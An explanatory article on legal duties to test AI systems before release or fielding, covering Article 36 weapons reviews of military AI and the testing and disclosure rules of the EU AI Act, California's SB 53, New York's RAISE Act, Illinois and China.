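# Mandatory legal and safety testing of AI systems: who should be bound, when, and by what standard

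## What a duty to test AI would be, and the weapons law it draws on

Mandatory testing of artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed legal duty to check an AI system for unlawful uses and dangerous behaviour before its developer releases it or an army fields it. Parts of such a duty already exist. Most states have accepted a treaty obligation to examine every new weapon for lawfulness before they adopt it, including weapons that run on AI. More recently, some legislatures have begun to require the companies that build the most capable AI models to test them. The two bodies of law developed separately, bind different parties and cover different faults. How far weapons law can serve as a template for the newer laws is an open question.

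In one hypothetical case, a software company finishes training a general-purpose model, an AI model that people can put to many uses, including some the company never planned. The model programs well enough to help an intruder break into a power grid's control systems. In a second case, a defence ministry buys a program that sifts surveillance data and proposes people and buildings to attack. An officer approves or rejects each proposal.

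The ministry's position is clearer. If its state belongs to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and the program counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare, the government must determine whether using it would break international law. Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that software that informs targeting decisions does count, and gives the examples of Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military used in Gaza to pick out suspected fighters and buildings.

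The Protocol binds states, so the company has no duties under it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the laws of war, only "encourages" technology companies to assess how armed forces might use their products. Any legal duty on the company to test for dangerous abilities must come from the AI statutes of the places where it does business. Where no statute applies, the company checks the model against its own safety framework, a written document that sets out the risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger level.

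### Legal review and safety testing

"Testing" here covers two activities. In a legal review, lawyers use technical evidence to determine whether and under what conditions a system can lawfully be used. A safety test is an experiment to find out what a system can do, how reliably it behaves and what harm it could cause.

A system can pass a safety test and fail a legal review, or the reverse. A laser weapon that blinds enemy soldiers might hit its target every time and never injure its crew, so engineers would find no fault with it. It would still fail a legal review, because states agreed in 1995 to ban lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, as the ICRC's *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* recounts. The company's model has thousands of lawful uses, so it would pass a legal review if the only question were whether anyone may lawfully use it. A safety test might still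 show that it gives a working plan for shutting down a substation to anybody who asks.

The two activities still depend on each other. A reviewer has to foresee what a system will do in normal use, and lawyers have traditionally relied on test data for this, such as a weapon's accuracy or error rate (Goussac and Liivoja, 2026, *Legal Reviews of Military AI*). With AI, such data may be less conclusive than they seem. Buchan gives the example of a weapon that has an excellent record of telling combatants from civilians, for reasons its developers cannot explain, and writes that its compliance so far "may be more luck than judgement".

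*Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), an earlier piece by Goussac and Liivoja for the Lieber Institute, describes the legal review as one source of advice among several. If the lawyers find the expected use unlawful, that should override any argument for going ahead, but even if they find it lawful, the people in charge can still reject the system on technical, strategic or ethical grounds.

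### What Article 36 requires

The ministry's duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A state that belongs to the treaty and studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would "in some or all circumstances" violate the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that state. A means of warfare is equipment, other than weapons, that directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method of warfare is how a force uses its weapons or means.

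The phrase "some or all" covers both weapons that are unlawful in every use and weapons that are unlawful only in some uses. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) illustrates the difference with poison, which is unlawful however a soldier uses it, and a precise weapon, which becomes unlawful only when somebody aims it at civilians. A review should keep the first kind out of the arsenal and restrict the use of the second, so it often results in a list of conditions.

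The duty requires a state to examine only the "normal or expected use" of a weapon. It need not consider every possible misuse, since a soldier can misuse almost any weapon. That limit is sensible for a missile, which has one buyer and a narrow purpose. For the company's model, it would leave out what people worry about, because the attack on the power grid is a stranger's misuse of a product sold for other purposes. A testing duty for general-purpose models could not simply copy this part of the rule.

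Article 36 also prescribes no procedure for the review. *The Shadowy Existence of the Weapons Review and Its Impact on Disarmament* (Dienelt, 2018) classes the review as an obligation of conduct, meaning that a state must carry it out, but the article does not specify what the state must do if the result is bad. States need not publish their findings. If a state makes a weapon and finds its use unlawful, Article 36 does not require it to stop selling the weapon abroad, though other treaties may forbid the sale.

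### From St Petersburg to Geneva

The idea of checking new weapons against humanitarian rules is much older than the Protocol. In 1863 Russian military authorities invented a bullet that exploded on contact with a hard surface, for blowing up ammunition wagons. According to a Swedish legal database's entry on the *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, they modified it four years later to explode on contact with soft substances as well, which meant human bodies. The Russian government then proposed an international ban. The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* outlawed explosive or incendiary projectiles under 400 grammes in wars among its parties. The parties reasoned that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, that disabling soldiers is enough to do this, and that weapons that uselessly aggravate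 their suffering exceed that aim.

The Declaration closes with a clause on "future improvements which science may effect in the armament of troops". In it, the parties only reserved the right to "come hereafter to an understanding" once somebody had drawn up a precise proposal. They had in mind a joint decision about new weapons. Buchan counts the clause as an early legal review obligation, but that is a generous reading, because nothing in the text requires a government to examine its own weapons.

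When governments negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, they again had to choose between judging new weapons together and leaving each state to judge its own. The experts who prepared the talks were already thinking about an "automation of the battlefield" that would leave the soldier a smaller role. Some delegations wanted an international body to deal with objectionable weapons, and their final proposal, draft Article 86 *bis*, came to a vote on 31 May 1977. It would have set up a committee of 31 states, elected for three years, with the ICRC as its secretariat. The committee would have recommended, by majority, bans or limits on conventional weapons that cause superfluous injury or have indiscriminate effects, and a special conference could then have turned the recommendations into treaties. The committee would not have cleared each new weapon before use, but states would still have faced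 a good deal more outside scrutiny than they do today.

The debate, recorded in the Swiss Federal Political Department's *Official Records of the Diplomatic Conference* (1978), divided roughly along lines of military power. Mexico, which led the campaign for the committee, argued that civilians had made up half the victims of the Second World War and about 80 per cent in Korea and Vietnam, and that rules on protecting civilians meant little without rules on weapons. Kuwait's delegate complained that small countries were too often "used as fields of experimentation by the great Powers". On the other side, the Soviet Union held that the subject was inseparable from disarmament and state security, which belonged in other forums. The United Kingdom objected that the committee would ignore military considerations and had no assured access to technical expertise. France said it would not consider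 itself bound.

The vote was 59 in favour and 32 against, with 10 abstentions, a little short of the two-thirds majority the conference required. The idea of an international mechanism therefore had clear majority support, although Goussac and Liivoja write that it "did not meet with widespread support". The states with the most advanced arsenals, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, all voted against it.

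The Protocol kept a duty on each state to review its own weapons. Bans on particular weapons went to a separate conference, which produced the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1980. The ban on blinding lasers was added to that treaty later. The British objection about expertise applies just as strongly to AI, but it now applies to national reviewers too, because companies hold much of the technical knowledge.

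### The three rules on attacks

A reviewer first looks for a specific ban, like the one on blinding lasers. No treaty bans target-nominating software as such, so the reviewer applies the general rules of international humanitarian law, which limits how armed conflict is fought. Three of these rules govern attacks. Suppose the ministry's program proposes an apartment building as a target because, according to its data, an enemy commander is staying there.

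The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. It rests on Articles 48, 51 and 52 of the Protocol, parts of which *War, Technology and the Law of Armed Conflict* reproduces. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. If the man in the building is a schoolteacher with a similar name, an attack on him is what the rule is meant to prevent. The Protocol also forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target.

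Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. An attack is unlawful if the attacker should expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because the test compares the harm and advantage expected beforehand, an unexpectedly bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation. The law sets no fixed ratio of harm to advantage. Killing a commander may justify some risk to his neighbours, but how much depends on what his death would achieve and how many families live nearby.

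Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan and carry out an attack to take practical steps known as precautions in attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that keep civilian harm low, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. An officer who has twenty seconds to approve each proposal from the program may not have enough time to verify the target.

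Commanders mostly apply these rules case by case in the field, which makes the rules hard to use in a peacetime check. The ICRC's 2006 guide therefore has reviewers assess whether a weapon will be *capable* of lawful use in foreseeable situations. A laboratory can measure how often the program misclassifies civilians as fighters, whether it shows the officer who else is in the building, and how long a proper verification takes, but it cannot measure whether harm is excessive.

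### Why weapons law is the model, and what a duty for AI would have to settle

Several features of Article 36 appeal to people who want compulsory checks on AI. As Buchan notes, it is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime, and it takes effect while a weapon is still being studied, long before anyone can be hurt. It doesn't depend on a list of forbidden technologies, so it covers inventions its drafters never imagined. The ICRC (2026) observes that some of the most effective humanitarian disarmament came from banning weapons before armies had widely developed and used them. This supports early reviews only indirectly, because it is evidence about bans.

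The more than 170 states that belong to the Protocol are clearly bound to review new weapons, but whether other states are is disputed. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) treats Article 36 as a restatement of the older duty to carry out one's obligations in good faith, which would bind every state. The United States, which is not a party, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and denies that customary law requires it to. Goussac and Liivoja find another basis for the duty in the first article of the Geneva Conventions, which commits states to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law. Buchan agrees that this commitment requires some review before a weapon reaches the battlefield, but considers it narrower than Article 36, which requires review to start earlier and to cover more law.

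A harder problem for the analogy is that a legal review only applies existing rules. Goussac and Liivoja stress that reviewers cannot use it to decide which uses of military AI should be off-limits. Weapons reviewers can apply the rules on attacks, but someone examining the company's model has far less to go on, because there is no comparably settled law on how much help with hacking a commercial product may give. A duty to test civilian AI would need a standard, and writing one may be harder than imposing the duty.

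Five design questions follow, and the case for making testing compulsory depends a good deal on the answers:

- Which systems should the duty cover? Article 36 is confined to weapons, means and methods of warfare, a boundary that general-purpose models cross easily.
- Which actors should it bind? The duty-holder, the party on whom the legal duty falls, is always a state under Article 36, while the evidence is often in the hands of a company.
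- At which stages should testing happen? Sari, in *Written evidence from Professor Aurel Sari*, told a British parliamentary inquiry that start-ups increasingly design military AI with private money before they deal with the government, so that the formal legal review may come late.
- What standard should a system have to meet? Lawful use in some circumstances is a low bar for a product that millions of people can obtain, and a safety standard needs its own measure of acceptable risk.
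- Should the rules for testing be public? Article 36 does not require it, and practice is uneven: Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, find that the UK defence ministry has published detailed guidance on the ethics of military AI and remarkably little on the law.

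## How a new-weapon review is carried out on an AI system

Article 36 prescribes no procedure. The closest thing to a common method comes from the ICRC's 2006 guide, which Buchan restates for AI. The reviewer asks whether Article 36 applies, looks for a specific ban, and then checks the system against the general rules, assuming its normal or expected use. The reviewer can then approve the system, refuse it, or approve it on conditions. The order of the steps is the same for AI systems, but most of the questions are harder to answer.

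### Who reviews, and on what evidence

A review usually starts when the office that wants the weapon submits it to the reviewing authority. When the ICRC compiled its guide, six states had shared their review procedures with it. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden assigned the work to a committee, while Australia and the United States each assigned it to one senior military lawyer, who consulted experts. Norway's committee had members from operational planning, logistics and the defence research institute. Sweden also appointed members from outside its defence ministry: weapons researchers, medical officials and an international lawyer from the foreign ministry.

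The ICRC holds that Article 36 implies a standing review body. Buchan reads the duty more loosely, as allowing review by an ad hoc committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander with a legal adviser, provided they know the law. But Buchan doubts that commanders would have the technical knowledge to review AI, or access to people who do. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army lawyers McKee and Colclough warn that the Army's central reviewing office cannot keep pace with the kind of battlefield innovation seen in Ukraine. They suggest that lawyers in the units do a preliminary review and send it up for final approval. The concerns about expertise and speed are both reasonable, but they are hard to satisfy together because a unit in the field has few people who can interpret a machine-learning test report.

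The ICRC's list of evidence for a review begins with a technical description of the weapon and its intended targets. The reviewer also needs to know how accurate and reliable the targeting mechanism is, how large an area the weapon covers, and whether its user can limit its effects in time and space. The list also includes the size of the wounds the weapon causes, the likely death rate among its victims, and the damage to the natural environment. Reviewers should have the power to order further tests. A state that buys a weapon must do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's opinion or another government's.

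Buchan adds that the lawyers reviewing an AI system must understand how the developers trained it and what the test results and computer models mean. They do not need to be engineers, but they must work closely with engineers, some of whom may come from the company that built the system.

### The questions in order

A vehicle with a machine gun is plainly a weapon, so Article 36 applies to it, but software that only advises a human is harder to classify. "New" means new to the state, so under the ICRC's guide an old design still needs a review when an army first acquires it.

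Next, the reviewer checks the system against the treaties the state has joined and the bans in customary law, the unwritten law that states create by consistent practice. The ICRC's list of prohibited weapons includes exploding bullets, poison, chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. AI is not on it, and Vestner and Borgesano confirm in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that neither treaties nor custom currently prohibit AI systems as such. An older ban may still apply to the hardware. If the vehicle's gun fires bullets that expand in the human body, the vehicle fails the review regardless of how well its software aims.

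Some states, including Britain and Norway, also consider how the law is likely to change, to avoid paying for a weapon that soon becomes illegal. This could matter for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target people, or whose behaviour nobody can sufficiently predict. Under such a treaty, the machine-gun vehicle would fail at this step.

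If no specific ban applies, the reviewer turns to the general bans. These forbid weapons that cause superfluous injury, weapons that do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, and weapons that are indiscriminate by nature because nobody can aim them at a specific military target or limit their effects. AI weapons are most likely to violate the last ban. The ICRC argues that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning changes how it functions after activation, since its user then lacks control over its effects.

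The reviewer must also consider the rules on attacks, which Vestner and Borgesano argue belong in the review whenever the system makes the targeting assessment itself. Other bodies of law are also relevant. For example, if an AI system is expected to be used for mass surveillance, Buchan would have the reviewer consider the right to privacy.

The ICRC wants reviewers to test weapons directly against the Martens clause, a treaty provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule covers them. Buchan finds that state practice does not support this and treats the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. On the ICRC's view, a reviewer could reject a machine that kills without a human decision even if no other rule forbade it.

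All of these checks are made for a particular use of the weapon. In Buchan's example, a reviewer should allow an autonomous incendiary weapon against structures and empty vehicles but not against people. The ministry therefore has to set out the expected targets, terrain and supervision in advance. For an AI system, this description also determines which test results are relevant.

The ICRC holds that the law requires development or purchase of a weapon to stop if the weapon is unlawful in all its expected uses. If it is unlawful only in some, the reviewer can demand design changes or attach conditions, which the armed forces then write into their rules of engagement or operating procedures. Buchan holds that technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that an AI system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer may restrict the system to defence, stable surroundings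 or direct human control. If these limits would not be enough, the armed forces cannot field the system.

### A worked example

Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a mounted machine gun that selects and engages targets by pre-programmed criteria. In tests, it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather. Buchan gives no figures, so the ones below are invented for illustration.

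Suppose that in good conditions the vehicle recognises 98 per cent of combatants and mistakes 1 per cent of civilians for combatants. In bad conditions, those figures are 80 and 20 per cent. It fires at everyone it classes as a combatant. The number of civilians it fires at depends heavily on how many are nearby. The table compares two places where the vehicle meets 1,000 people: a front line with 990 combatants and 10 civilians, and a town with 100 combatants and 900 civilians.

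| Place and conditions (illustrative) | Combatants fired at | Civilians fired at | Civilians as a share of all people fired at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front line, good conditions | 970 | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| Front line, bad conditions | 792 | 2 | 0.25% |
| Town, good conditions | 98 | 9 | 8% |
| Town, bad conditions | 80 | 180 | 69% |

In the town, even at its most accurate, the vehicle fires at nine civilians and 98 combatants, so about one in twelve of its targets is a civilian, a much higher share than at the front in a storm. A speed limit and a weather rule would therefore not make the vehicle acceptable there. The law sets no maximum error rate, but a reviewer would struggle to reconcile one in twelve with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

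The reviewer should also ask how many trials the figures are based on. If the 1 per cent comes from two mistakes in 200 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 3.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. In the town that would mean 32 civilians instead of nine, or a quarter of everyone fired at. The tests also changed speed, ground and weather together, so nobody knows which of them causes the errors. Until the engineers vary them one at a time, a cautious reviewer would restrict all three.

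From these figures, a reviewer might derive the following conditions:

- The vehicle may fire autonomously only at the speeds, on the ground and in the weather in which it did well. Ideally, the developer adds a lock that disables autonomous fire outside those limits.
- Commanders may use this mode only where they have good, recent information that civilians are absent.
- Each mission has a fixed area and a time limit, short enough that neither the weather nor the whereabouts of civilians is likely to change much.
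- An operator watches throughout and can stop the vehicle. If the radio link fails, it stops firing.
- Anywhere else, a person selects each target.

The conditions on place, time and supervision resemble limits that the ICRC wants in a treaty. The ICRC reasons that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know who or what will trigger a strike. The user must therefore judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, which nobody can do for a large town over a week.

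The figures also don't cover combatants who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The law protects them from attack, but a machine that is good at recognising combatants may well identify them as targets and shoot. Without test results on surrendering and wounded soldiers, the reviewer has no basis for approving autonomous fire at people, even at the front. The reviewer could still approve it against military vehicles under similar limits, if separate tests supported that.

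In Buchan's own, milder solution, the reviewer gives commanders a checklist of considerations to help them deploy the vehicle only where it can comply with the rule of distinction. But a commander would have no way of seeing the vehicle's error rate rise as rain sets in, which is an argument for firm limits instead. A checklist may suit a weapon whose failures are obvious to its user.

Some risks come from a system's purpose, and accuracy tests will not reveal them. Buchan's example is Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracks targets to their homes. The system may correctly identify the man and his address, and the strike may still kill his family and neighbours. Buchan would have reviewers warn commanders of this risk and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack. Reviewers should also remind commanders that they may be able to wait until fewer people are around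 or use a smaller munition.

### Four features of AI that limit a review

The vehicle is fairly easy to review because it has one function and the reviewer has test results for it. Goussac and Liivoja identify four features of military AI that make reviews less effective: its breadth, its iterative development, its doubtful reliability, and industry's control of the information.

They use "breadth" to mean that AI is a set of techniques with uses across an armed force, from targeting to intelligence and command. The same image-recognition model could be used to aim a gun in wartime and to monitor a border in peacetime. For border monitoring, human rights law may matter more than the law of armed conflict, and if the model's output informs a decision to use force in self-defence, the law on when states may use force also applies. Reviewers who have specialised in weapons law may know little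 about these fields. Because the lawfulness of such a system depends more on the circumstances of its use than on its design, a simple verdict of "permitted" or "prohibited" is of little use.

A review also normally takes place at a fixed point, on the assumption that the system will stay much the same afterwards. But AI developers keep retraining and updating their products, which armed forces increasingly buy as a service. McKee and Colclough describe a scenario in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the sensors no longer recognise the tanks, and the army needs new software within hours. There is no settled view on how large a change should trigger a new review.

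Reviewers depend on test data, but AI systems can be unreliable as well as opaque. They can perform far worse when conditions differ from those in their training data. If the developers trained and tested the vehicle in a desert, its 1 per cent error rate is a poor guide to its performance in a snowy forest. An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Buchan mentions altering the look of a school bus so that the system takes it for a military transport. Goussac and Liivoja point to manipulated training data, which can cause errors that testing under normal conditions would not reveal. Realistic simulations would help, but Vestner and Borgesano note that they remain very hard to build.

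Finally, the state has the duty to review, but private developers hold much of the information and expertise. Trade secrets, fear of liability and classification rules can all keep test data from the reviewer, who may also lack the training to interpret them. This looks like the easiest of the four problems to reduce, because a defence ministry can make access to the data a condition of the contract. But even with that condition, a company can't explain a model that its own engineers don't understand.

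### Adapting the review

In their earlier piece for the Lieber Institute, Goussac and Liivoja suggest several adaptations, including a functional approach taken from the weapons-law specialist Damian Copeland. The reviewer lists what a system does, asks whether international law regulates any of those functions, and checks that the system can comply, without having to settle whether it is "new" or a "weapon". This deals with much of the problem of breadth, and it would avoid a long argument about definitions for the ministry's target-nominating program.

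They also want states to build reviews into fast procurement at planned points, so that hurried purchases don't skip them, and to work out in advance how to obtain and use the developers' data. Vestner and Borgesano see a possible model in Germany, which reviews cyber tools while planning the operation that will use them. This gives the reviewing lawyer a specific operation to assess the tool against, but it also exposes the lawyer to pressure from people who already want to launch it.

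These changes should improve the timing of reviews and the information reviewers have, but they will not make an opaque model predictable. A reviewer can still only approve such a model under narrow conditions or refuse it.

Goussac and Liivoja conclude that legal reviews are essential but insufficient. They are essential because the law requires them and because, without an international verification regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons, national reviews are the main way for a state to show others that it can use its military AI lawfully. To show this, a state has to be open about how it conducts reviews, but it need not publish the results.

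Reviews are insufficient partly because of the four features, but the more fundamental reason is that a national procedure cannot produce a shared view of what the law should demand. The ICRC reaches the same conclusion and adds that states disagree about which limits on autonomous weapons already follow from existing law. Two competent reviewers in different countries could therefore study the same vehicle and test data, and one could approve it while the other refused.

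### How many states conduct reviews

Most states that have accepted the duty do not appear to carry it out. In 2006 the ICRC knew of nine states with a review mechanism. The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) reported that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews, and that only Australia and New Zealand were on record as doing so in the Asia-Pacific. Jevglevskaja's later count, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, was "at least twenty", when the Protocol had 174 parties.

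Jevglevskaja's list adds eleven states to the ICRC's nine. Jevglevskaja interviewed the reviewing authorities of Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland. The other seven states, Argentina, Denmark, Mexico, Russia, Italy, Finland and Israel, had told other governments in treaty talks that they conduct reviews or comply with Article 36. These statements are weaker evidence than a published procedure, though Denmark later published its rules. Two of the twenty states, the United States and Israel, are not parties to Additional Protocol I, so 18 of its 174 parties, or about one in ten, are known to conduct reviews.

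The true number may be higher, since reviews are usually secret. Buchan nonetheless concludes that many parties probably do not meet their obligation. Cost is one likely reason. The Strategist notes that gathering evidence for a review can be expensive, and that the cost rises as weapons become more sophisticated. Jevglevskaja reports that many states may be relying on other states' reviews, which the ICRC's guide does not accept as a substitute. India has been sceptical of Article 36 reviews in general, and China and Brazil have questioned their usefulness for autonomous weapons.

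States that review new weapons have begun to compare methods. Fourteen of them took part in a British forum in 2015, according to the UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016). Australia has since convened three expert meetings on autonomous weapons. At the latest, in Geneva in March 2025, government experts described how their countries review autonomous and AI-enabled systems (*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

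The United States had a formal review mechanism in 1974, three years before the Protocol existed. Under current policy, as McKee and Colclough describe it, an authorised lawyer must review every new or modified weapon and ask whether it is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. If the weapon passes, the lawyer considers what restrictions its use may need. Israel first presented its approach publicly in 2016, and called legal reviews "the best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful means of warfare. Neither government accepts that Article 36 binds it, and a government can change its own policy far more easily than escape a legal duty.

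### Whether the duty binds states outside the Protocol

The duty would bind non-parties if it had become customary law. A rule becomes customary when states follow it widely and consistently and believe the law obliges them to. State practice on Article 36 is hard to interpret because, when nearly every state belongs to a treaty, its members may be acting only to keep their treaty promises, and few states remain outside it whose behaviour could show whether a separate rule exists. International lawyers call this the Baxter paradox.

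Courts have sometimes avoided the paradox by treating very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of custom, and Buchan notes that this argument is stronger when successive treaties repeat the rule. Here the earlier treaty would have to be the St Petersburg Declaration, which is weak support because it never obliged governments to examine their own weapons. Few states are known to carry out reviews, which also counts against custom. The conduct of non-parties carries particular weight on this question, and it too counts against custom, because neither the United States nor Israel calls its reviews a legal duty.

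The ICRC argues instead that good faith requires a state forbidden to use unlawful weapons to check what it acquires. That is a good reason for every state to conduct reviews, but it doesn't show that states do conduct them, and a customary rule requires such practice. Vestner and Borgesano describe scholars as divided. The evidence so far only weakly supports the claim that all of Article 36 has become customary law.

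Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which commits states to "ensure respect" for the Conventions, offers a firmer basis. Goussac and Liivoja read it as a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent violations. A state that fields an AI system without checking whether it can be used lawfully has not taken such a step. The United States and Israel are parties to the Conventions, so this argument applies to them whatever the status of Article 36.

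In some respects Common Article 1 suits AI better. It does not mention new weapons, means or methods, so it can apply to software that is none of these. It also continues to apply after a system enters service and begins to change. But on Buchan's narrower reading, a government could comply by reviewing the machine-gun vehicle a week before sending it to the front, even if it had paid for the whole fleet long before.

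## What AI laws and current bills require

Unlike Article 36, which binds states and covers weapons, most AI laws bind companies and have little to do with weapons. Some require developers to test their models, others mainly require them to publish how they test, and several proposals in the US Congress would let an authority forbid a release. These rules can be compared with each other and with weapons law on six points: whom they bind, which systems they cover, when the duty applies, what test or standard they set, what must be made public, and what follows a failure.

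Many of the laws use a compute threshold, which is the amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a duty applies. To see where the thresholds fall, suppose the software company from the earlier example used 2 × 10²⁶ operations (a 2 followed by 26 zeros) to train its model, took in $600 million last year, and has spent $2 billion on AI over the past three years. As before, its model can help an intruder break into a power grid.

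### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, covers the widest range of systems. It mainly binds providers, who develop an AI system or model and put it on the EU market, wherever they are based. Organisations that only use a system have lighter duties. The Act has one set of rules for "high-risk" systems and another for general-purpose models.

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check, such as a lift or a medical device. It is also high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or running critical infrastructure. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most of the listed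 purposes, providers assess their own systems. Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider chooses beforehand.

These rules go further than Article 36 in two respects. The provider has to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", while a weapons reviewer looks only at normal or expected use. The provider must also repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Weapons reviewers have no agreed rule on when an update requires a new review.

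Providers must register most systems with a listed purpose in an EU database, much of which is public. Authorities can order a system that breaks the rules off the market, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

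The company's model falls under the second set of rules. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and this one took twenty times as many. The company must notify the Commission, evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach them.

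The Act sets no pass mark for these evaluations, and the company does not need permission to release the model. Under a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, companies set their own acceptable level of risk and report their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. The Act requires them to publish a summary of the training data, but not test results. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

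Article 2 of the Act excludes systems developed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the Act does not cover the ministry's target-nominating program, even if a private company built it. If the same company sold the program to the police, the Act would apply to that use. Article 2 also excludes systems and models made solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except trials in real-world conditions. In weapons law, by contrast, Article 36 applies from the moment a state studies a new weapon.

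### California, New York and Illinois

The American state laws are narrower and rely mostly on disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models (those at or near the highest capability) by having companies adopt and publish safety frameworks.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, came first and took effect in January 2026. It binds "frontier developers", which are developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The company in the example exceeds both thresholds, so it counts as large.

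A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company assesses "catastrophic risk". According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the core of the definition is serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Deaths also count. The state laws require the harm to come from a single incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Thousands of small frauds that added up to the same damage would therefore not meet the definition.

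When the company releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal deployment, the use of a model inside the organisation that built it. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

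SB 53 sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, but it legally binds each company to the framework that the company writes for itself. If the company's tests show that a model can plan an attack on a substation, the company may still release it, provided that its framework allows this. The company may change the framework, but must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Because precise commitments are easier to break, a cautious company has a reason to write vague ones.

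In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) defends the approach of California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing fast. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies have a role in checking companies' claims, but at present companies do the testing and the state mostly reads their reports. Ziosi concedes that California still needs more evaluators and fuller incident reports, and that SB 53 should not be the final law on the subject.

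New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amended law follows California's closely. It applies from January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *A View from DC*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the same range for the state laws.

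Illinois followed with a law that began as Senate Bill 315. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states have built their oversight around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute considers this the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois.

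Unlike the EU AI Act, the state laws have no blanket exclusion for military systems, but SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. The Pentagon's use of a model is therefore largely outside SB 53, though the law still applies to the company that trained the model.

### China's pre-release rules

Since 2023, China has required a security check before some generative AI services are released. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithms with the authorities. The Measures do not cover organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

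China's technical standard is more specific than anything in the Western laws. Under 2024 guidance from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, a company should build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. It then draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse.

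A numerical pass mark is easy to enforce, but this one would reveal little about the company's model. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. The listed risks also mainly concern what a model writes, such as politically forbidden, discriminatory or false statements, so a high score would not show that the model is unable to break into a power grid.

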